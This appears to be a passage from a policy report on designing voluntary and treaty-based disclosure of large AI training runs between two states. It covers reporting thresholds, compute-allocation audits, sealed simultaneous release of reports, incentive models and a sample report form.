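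These evaluators have less access than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of another research group said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

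Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet Altman's commitment, and the published terms support him. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, adds that OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI has treated its compute figures as competitively sensitive since GPT-4, so it could use that exception to withhold them.

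Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

No published evaluator assignment includes checking a training compute figure. METR's work at OpenAI comes closest, because METR will examine saved versions of the model and training records from one very large run. But its task is to find misbehaviour, and its access comes from a voluntary agreement that gives no government a right to METR's findings. If OpenAI were in State A, METR's staff could see far more of the evidence than any official in State B, but they could confirm a compute figure to State B only if the terms of their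 access allowed it.

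## How a voluntary compute-disclosure regime could be designed

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see far more than they are allowed to report, and no law requires either company to tell State B about a training run. States A and B could invite developers to disclose large runs voluntarily, but the developers would need a form, a recipient and a reason to disclose. Most existing proposals cover disclosure by a company to its own government or public, so A and B would have to adapt them.

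### Who reports, and about which runs

A developer knows best what it is training and can produce both model-based and hardware-based estimates of the compute. A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours but often can't tell what the chips were doing. Neither can report a run by a country's defence ministry. The simplest arrangement is for developers to file their own reports and for each government to file for its own laboratories. A government with secret runs would then have to declare them or sign a list it knows is incomplete, which may be enough to keep it from joining.

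If a company sends nothing, B can't tell whether it had no large run or decided not to report one. A yearly statement of "no runs above 10²⁶ FLOP" would remove the doubt. Many governments stopped filing similar "nothing to report" statements with the UN arms register, so it would be better to ask only companies that could carry out a run that large. At 8-bit precision, such a run takes about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, so A and B could ask every company that owns or rents at least that many.

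A lower threshold would cover more developers but might produce more reports than anyone reads. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agreement to start at that level, according to Scholefield and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would begin oversight at 10²² FLOP. One server with eight H100-type chips could reach that figure in about five weeks. MIRI wants to stop all progress towards AI that is much smarter than people, which may justify watching such small projects. A and B only want to avoid surprise, so 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable starting threshold for them.

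The counting rule also affects how developers behave. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguities in the accounting create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for designing a standard. The principles are meant to make the rules harder to game and to avoid penalising developers for reducing risks. If a rule counted the compute used for safety tests, for example, a developer just under the threshold might run fewer of them.

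### Reporting how a company divides its compute

A reporting threshold for single training runs, if set above 10²⁵ FLOP, misses a hundred experiments of that size. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) avoids this problem by accounting for all the computation on a company's chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to slow AI development by moving compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Outsiders would need to check that the compute had moved, so the scheme begins with disclosure.

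A company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user or account responsible, plus details that depend on the kind of work. For a research job, these include the code, the data and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both capability and safety counts as capability work. Spare chips, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use go into a separate idle category.

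The company publishes the resulting shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent goes to capability research, 19 per cent to serving customers, 4 per cent to checking for misuse and 4 per cent to other research, while 7 per cent is idle. The last 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds back into training. An outside auditor verifies the figures. The company also publishes its method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside the capability category. It selects these projects at random, weighted by the compute they used.

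The random draw would make large projects hard to hide. A project that used 10 per cent of the compute in the category would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws. For a project that used 1 per cent, the chance would be about 26 per cent. Splitting a project into pieces would not help, because the chance of drawing at least one piece would be the same as the chance of drawing the whole. To hide a project that had been drawn, the company would have to convince the auditor with a misleading description.

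Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company ordered to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about research on chips outside the company's accounts and capability work that the company classifies as something else, neither of which requires an explicit lie. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure, but this is an estimate for a scheme that no company appears to have run in full. In the blog version of their proposal, they say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". They also roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

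An error of 6 per cent could still be too large for A and B. If a company with a million H100-type chips misreported 6 per cent of its compute, those 60,000 chips could complete a run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to look for hidden chips as well as check what the visible ones did.

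Percentages also leave out the total amount of compute. If capability research takes 64 per cent of a million H100-type chips, it can use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed. The same share of 100,000 chips gives a tenth as much. B would want the total chip-hours too.

Anthropic published a limited disclosure of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. About 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability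 work, so a rival that divided such work evenly between the two would report a higher safety share for identical projects. Anthropic thinks other laboratories could publish comparable figures but acknowledges that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Lifland has another reason for looking beyond single runs. If companies only delay their large runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and capability may jump when the next run starts. B could receive an accurate report of that run and still be surprised by the result. Reports on single runs are still the better place for A and B to start, because they are shorter and B can learn from them when a large new model may appear.

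### Exact figures or ranges, and before or after training

An exact figure lets the recipient compare reports across years and check them against energy use or chip-hours. It can also look more precise than it is, because the two counting methods often disagree. A range reveals less. With boundaries at 1, 2, 5 and 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ would appear as "2 to 5". But a company could more than double its largest run, from 2.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶, without any change in its report. It could reduce this problem by publishing the range and giving the exact figure to someone in confidence.

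The scheme could include reports both before and after training. A report after training is less of a burden on the developer but gives no advance warning. A company unwilling to reveal its plans could submit its first report as a sealed notice, which the recipient would open when the model was released. The recipient would lose the warning but could still compare the plan with the result.

Haydn Belfield makes the case for early disclosure in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, which he wrote in January 2025 about the Seoul commitments. Besides the dates, compute, training data and expected capabilities, he suggests four kinds of information that companies could share in advance:

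- how they will watch for unexpected abilities and risks during training
- the location, owner, energy source and total computing power of the cluster
- how they protect the site, the staff and the computer systems
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Belfield thinks the burden would be small, because a company planning such an expensive project already has all this information. Readers can also check the items against one another. Scaling laws link the compute, the length of training, the amount of data and the expected capability, so a company that reports enormous compute and a modest expected result should be ready to explain the mismatch. Early notice would let security agencies protect the site and let testers reserve staff. Belfield would also like schools, universities and job centres to prepare, but they could do so only if the company published at least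 the dates.

### Who should see the report

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favour publication but accept that some sensitive information should go only to the US government. They wrote in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. Their full report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American research organisation, lists five categories of information: the science of AI progress, AI's ability to do AI research, each company's progress in automating its own research, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave.

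The category on each company's progress includes how much compute it actually uses, divided among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research outside training, and commercial inference. IFP would keep disclosure of these figures voluntary and legally require companies to publish only matters related to risk management. It wants employees to press their leaders to publish the compute figures, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to help make publication normal again. Companies can accept voluntary disclosure more easily, but they can also easily stop when it becomes inconvenient.

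If a company reports to its own government instead of the public, its competitors don't see the report. Belfield suggests dividing some subjects between the two audiences. For instance, a company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments and give its government the details that an attacker could use. State B would still depend on State A to pass the report on.

The other possibility is to use a third party that both sides trust. METR, for example, worked with confidential data when it reviewed Anthropic's progress in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the published report, saying that the details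 were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. A third party can see better evidence than the public can, but the public has to trust its conclusion. Lifland would accept this, since he considers publication desirable but less necessary than verification.

Belfield says companies shouldn't face antitrust problems if they give sensitive information to the public or to governments, but might if they share it privately with selected competitors. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting what they share or sharing it through a third party or a government process.

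### Why two developers might both stay silent

The choice of recipient also affects whether developers report at all. Suppose two developers each gain 4 from reading the other's report and lose 2 by revealing their own (the numbers are invented). The first number in each cell of the table is the first developer's result.

| | Second developer reports | Second developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
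| First developer reports | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| First developer stays silent | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the second developer reports, the first gets 4 by staying silent and 2 by reporting. If the second stays silent, the first gets 0 by staying silent and −2 by reporting. The first developer therefore gets 2 more by staying silent, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get 0, although both would get 2 if they reported. IFP says policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, but here a developer that reports alone is at a disadvantage.

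A trusted third party can ensure that neither of two developers discloses its training compute alone. Each developer sends the third party a sealed report. If both reports arrive by the deadline, the third party releases them at the same time. If only one arrives, the third party returns it unopened.

| | Second developer files | Second developer doesn't file |
|---|---|---|
| First developer files | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
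| First developer doesn't file | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A developer that files can now gain 2 and can't lose anything. But if each developer expects the other not to file, neither expects to gain by filing. If preparing the report lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, it should file only if it thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the other will. A public promise by both chief executives would probably be enough to raise each developer's estimate above that.

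The arrangement gets harder with more developers. If the holder publishes the reports, a third company can read them without filing its own. The holder could restrict the reports to companies that filed, but that is close to the private sharing among competitors that Belfield warns about. This restriction might be acceptable if a government ran the process. If the holder waited for every developer to file before releasing any reports, one refusal would block the exchange.

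All this assumes the reports are true. A developer that files a convincing false report still gains 4 from the other developer's honest one, but avoids the loss of 2. If both file false reports, neither is worth anything.

Repeating the exchange every year gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose a developer values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, has a chance *q* of being caught in each year that it lies, and loses access permanently once caught. If the other developer is always honest, the total values are:

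honest reporting = 2 / (1 − *δ*)

lying every year = 4 / (1 − *δ*(1 − *q*))

With *δ* = 0.95, honest reporting is worth 40. Lying is worth less than that if *q* is above about 5.3 per cent, so even weak checks could be enough. This result depends on the other developer actually ending the exchange for good, and it covers only runs of ordinary sensitivity. If revealing a military run would lower its owner's payoff by 5, the honest exchange would leave the owner with −1, and it wouldn't file even with simultaneous release.

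### When a report is wrong or missing

Harsh penalties deter false reports but also give companies a reason not to join. A voluntary scheme should therefore treat mistakes leniently. If a company reports 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later finds the total was 3.6 × 10²⁶, it should be able to correct the figure without consequences. If a report is late, the holder of the reports could send a reminder, allow two weeks and then publish the company's name. A company that refuses to explain a large discrepancy could lose access to the others' reports.

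Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry legal risk, so they would have companies first put their compute disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Later, the disclosures would move into financial disclosures or become compulsory. Executives could still lie, and staff could deceive their own leaders, but Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they are answerable for them.

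Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public show some of what financial disclosure adds. It filed its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call it the first largely audited view of a leading AI company's finances. But they object that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much it earns through each. Anthropic had also not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies, and Strauss and O'Reilly want the US securities regulator to ask for more. Legal liability helps only if the rules specify what a company has to disclose. It also doesn't help with training runs by a government laboratory, which has no shareholders.

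### A sample report

Suppose a company in State A plans to start a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 31 March 2027. The company files its first notice with the holder 30 days earlier. The holder shows some entries to both governments at once and publishes a few of them after the model is released.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company X, State A | Governments; public after release |
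| Stage | First notice, 1 March 2027 | Governments |
| Expected training dates | 31 March to 29 June 2027 | Governments |
| Range of training compute | 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Governments; public after release |
| Model-based estimate | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Holder |
| Hardware-based estimate | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Holder |
| Combined estimate | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Holder |
| Hardware | 103,000 H100-type chips at 40 per cent of 16-bit speed | Holder |
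| Site | One data centre in State A, 144 MW before cooling | Holder |
| Work included | Pre-training, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data | Governments; public after release |
| Earlier model used | None | Governments |
| Biological sequence data | None | Governments |
| Outside testing | Two groups, six weeks each | Governments; public after release |

The combined estimate is the geometric mean of the other two. The holder can check that the stated compute follows from the hardware entry and that 144 MW for 90 days comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours. If the company agrees to share its electricity records, the holder can compare them with that figure. B's officials learn the dates and the range, which is enough to prepare for a new model but not to work out how efficiently the company uses its chips.

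The company would send an update when it committed the chips and a final report when training ended. If training took 98 days instead of 90 and used proportionally more data, the combined figure would rise to about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still in the same range.

### Turning the form into a treaty annex

The same form could become an annex to A and B's agreement. The main text would need a short clause such as this:

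> Each Party shall send the Secretariat the report set out in Annex 1 at least 30 days before any training run above the threshold in Annex 2 begins on its territory.

The word "shall" turns the invitation into a duty on the state, which would pass it on to its developers through domestic law. The joint secretariat would replace the holder, and the companies' earlier reports could supply much of the baseline declaration. A missing report would put A in breach of the treaty, whereas under the voluntary regime a company would only lose its place in an exchange.

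Annex 2 keeps the threshold separate so that it is easier to revise. Scholefield and colleagues note that several laws and bills let officials revise their thresholds. Executive Order 14110, for example, let the US Commerce Secretary do so. MIRI's draft treaty gives this power to its technical secretariat.

In other respects MIRI's draft differs sharply from this annex, because it sets up a licensing system, whereas a company reporting to A and B needs nobody's permission. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so every run reportable to A and B would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state has to send the treaty's agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute before training starts, and let the agency's staff inspect the data under supervision. The run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline.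 The agency can also ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

MIRI's agency keeps the reports secret unless it finds a violation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a more open approach in Plan A, a rival proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The operator of any data centre that trains AI would enter basic information, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database, and would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run. Plan A's reports can be public because they contain much less than MIRI's agency receives, which includes the code itself.

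Scholefield and colleagues propose an option between a notice and a ban. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A and B could add such powers to their treaty later. Auditors would already know from the form which runs to examine and when.

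### Objections

Companies will object that the reports expose trade secrets. Belfield accepts that dates and compute can reveal costs, performance and release plans. IFP argues that leading companies in both the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in knowing what each company is doing outweighs that company's commercial concerns. But IFP would let companies withhold some breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign rivals don't know about. State B is a foreign rival, so it should expect the most important information to be missing.

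Some financial information is already public. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That total doesn't reveal the size of any one run, but a competitor that knows it would probably learn little more from a range published after release. Planned dates are more sensitive, and for a military run even the range may be too sensitive to publish. The holder is also a security risk, since anyone who broke into its computers could read every company's plans. It should collect no more than the form requires and delete the details once it has checked the final report.

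Published figures might also encourage companies to compete for the largest run. A company could advertise its place at the top of the list, and a government might want a national champion to match it. The holder could discourage this by publishing all the reports on one day, without a ranking, and by using "above 10²⁷ FLOP" as the highest public range. The public would then not see the growth of the largest runs, but the holder would still have the exact figures. Companies already boast about their data centres, so the additional effect may be small. Larsen and Dean hope for the opposite kind of competition, where companies that can prove they are slowing down put pressure on the rest. Nobody has evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

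Developers might also keep their runs just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. This is a good argument when a developer would have to cut a run from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 9 × 10²⁵, but it is much weaker for a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which needs a cut of only 18 per cent. A and B could ask companies for a yearly count of their runs between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, without dates or other details. A sudden cluster in that range would suggest that developers were avoiding the form. Few should accept a worse model just to avoid it, since the form doesn't restrict training.

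The hardest objection to answer is that only developers with little to hide will report. The holder's exchange gives others a reason to join if they want their rivals' figures, but not if they value their own secrecy more. Larsen and Dean argue that later regulation would be faster to write and more workable if companies had already built and tested a procedure. Even a few companies' experience could improve the form before it became compulsory, but the first lists would still be incomplete. B should read them as information about the companies that filed, and keep looking for training runs by those that didn't.
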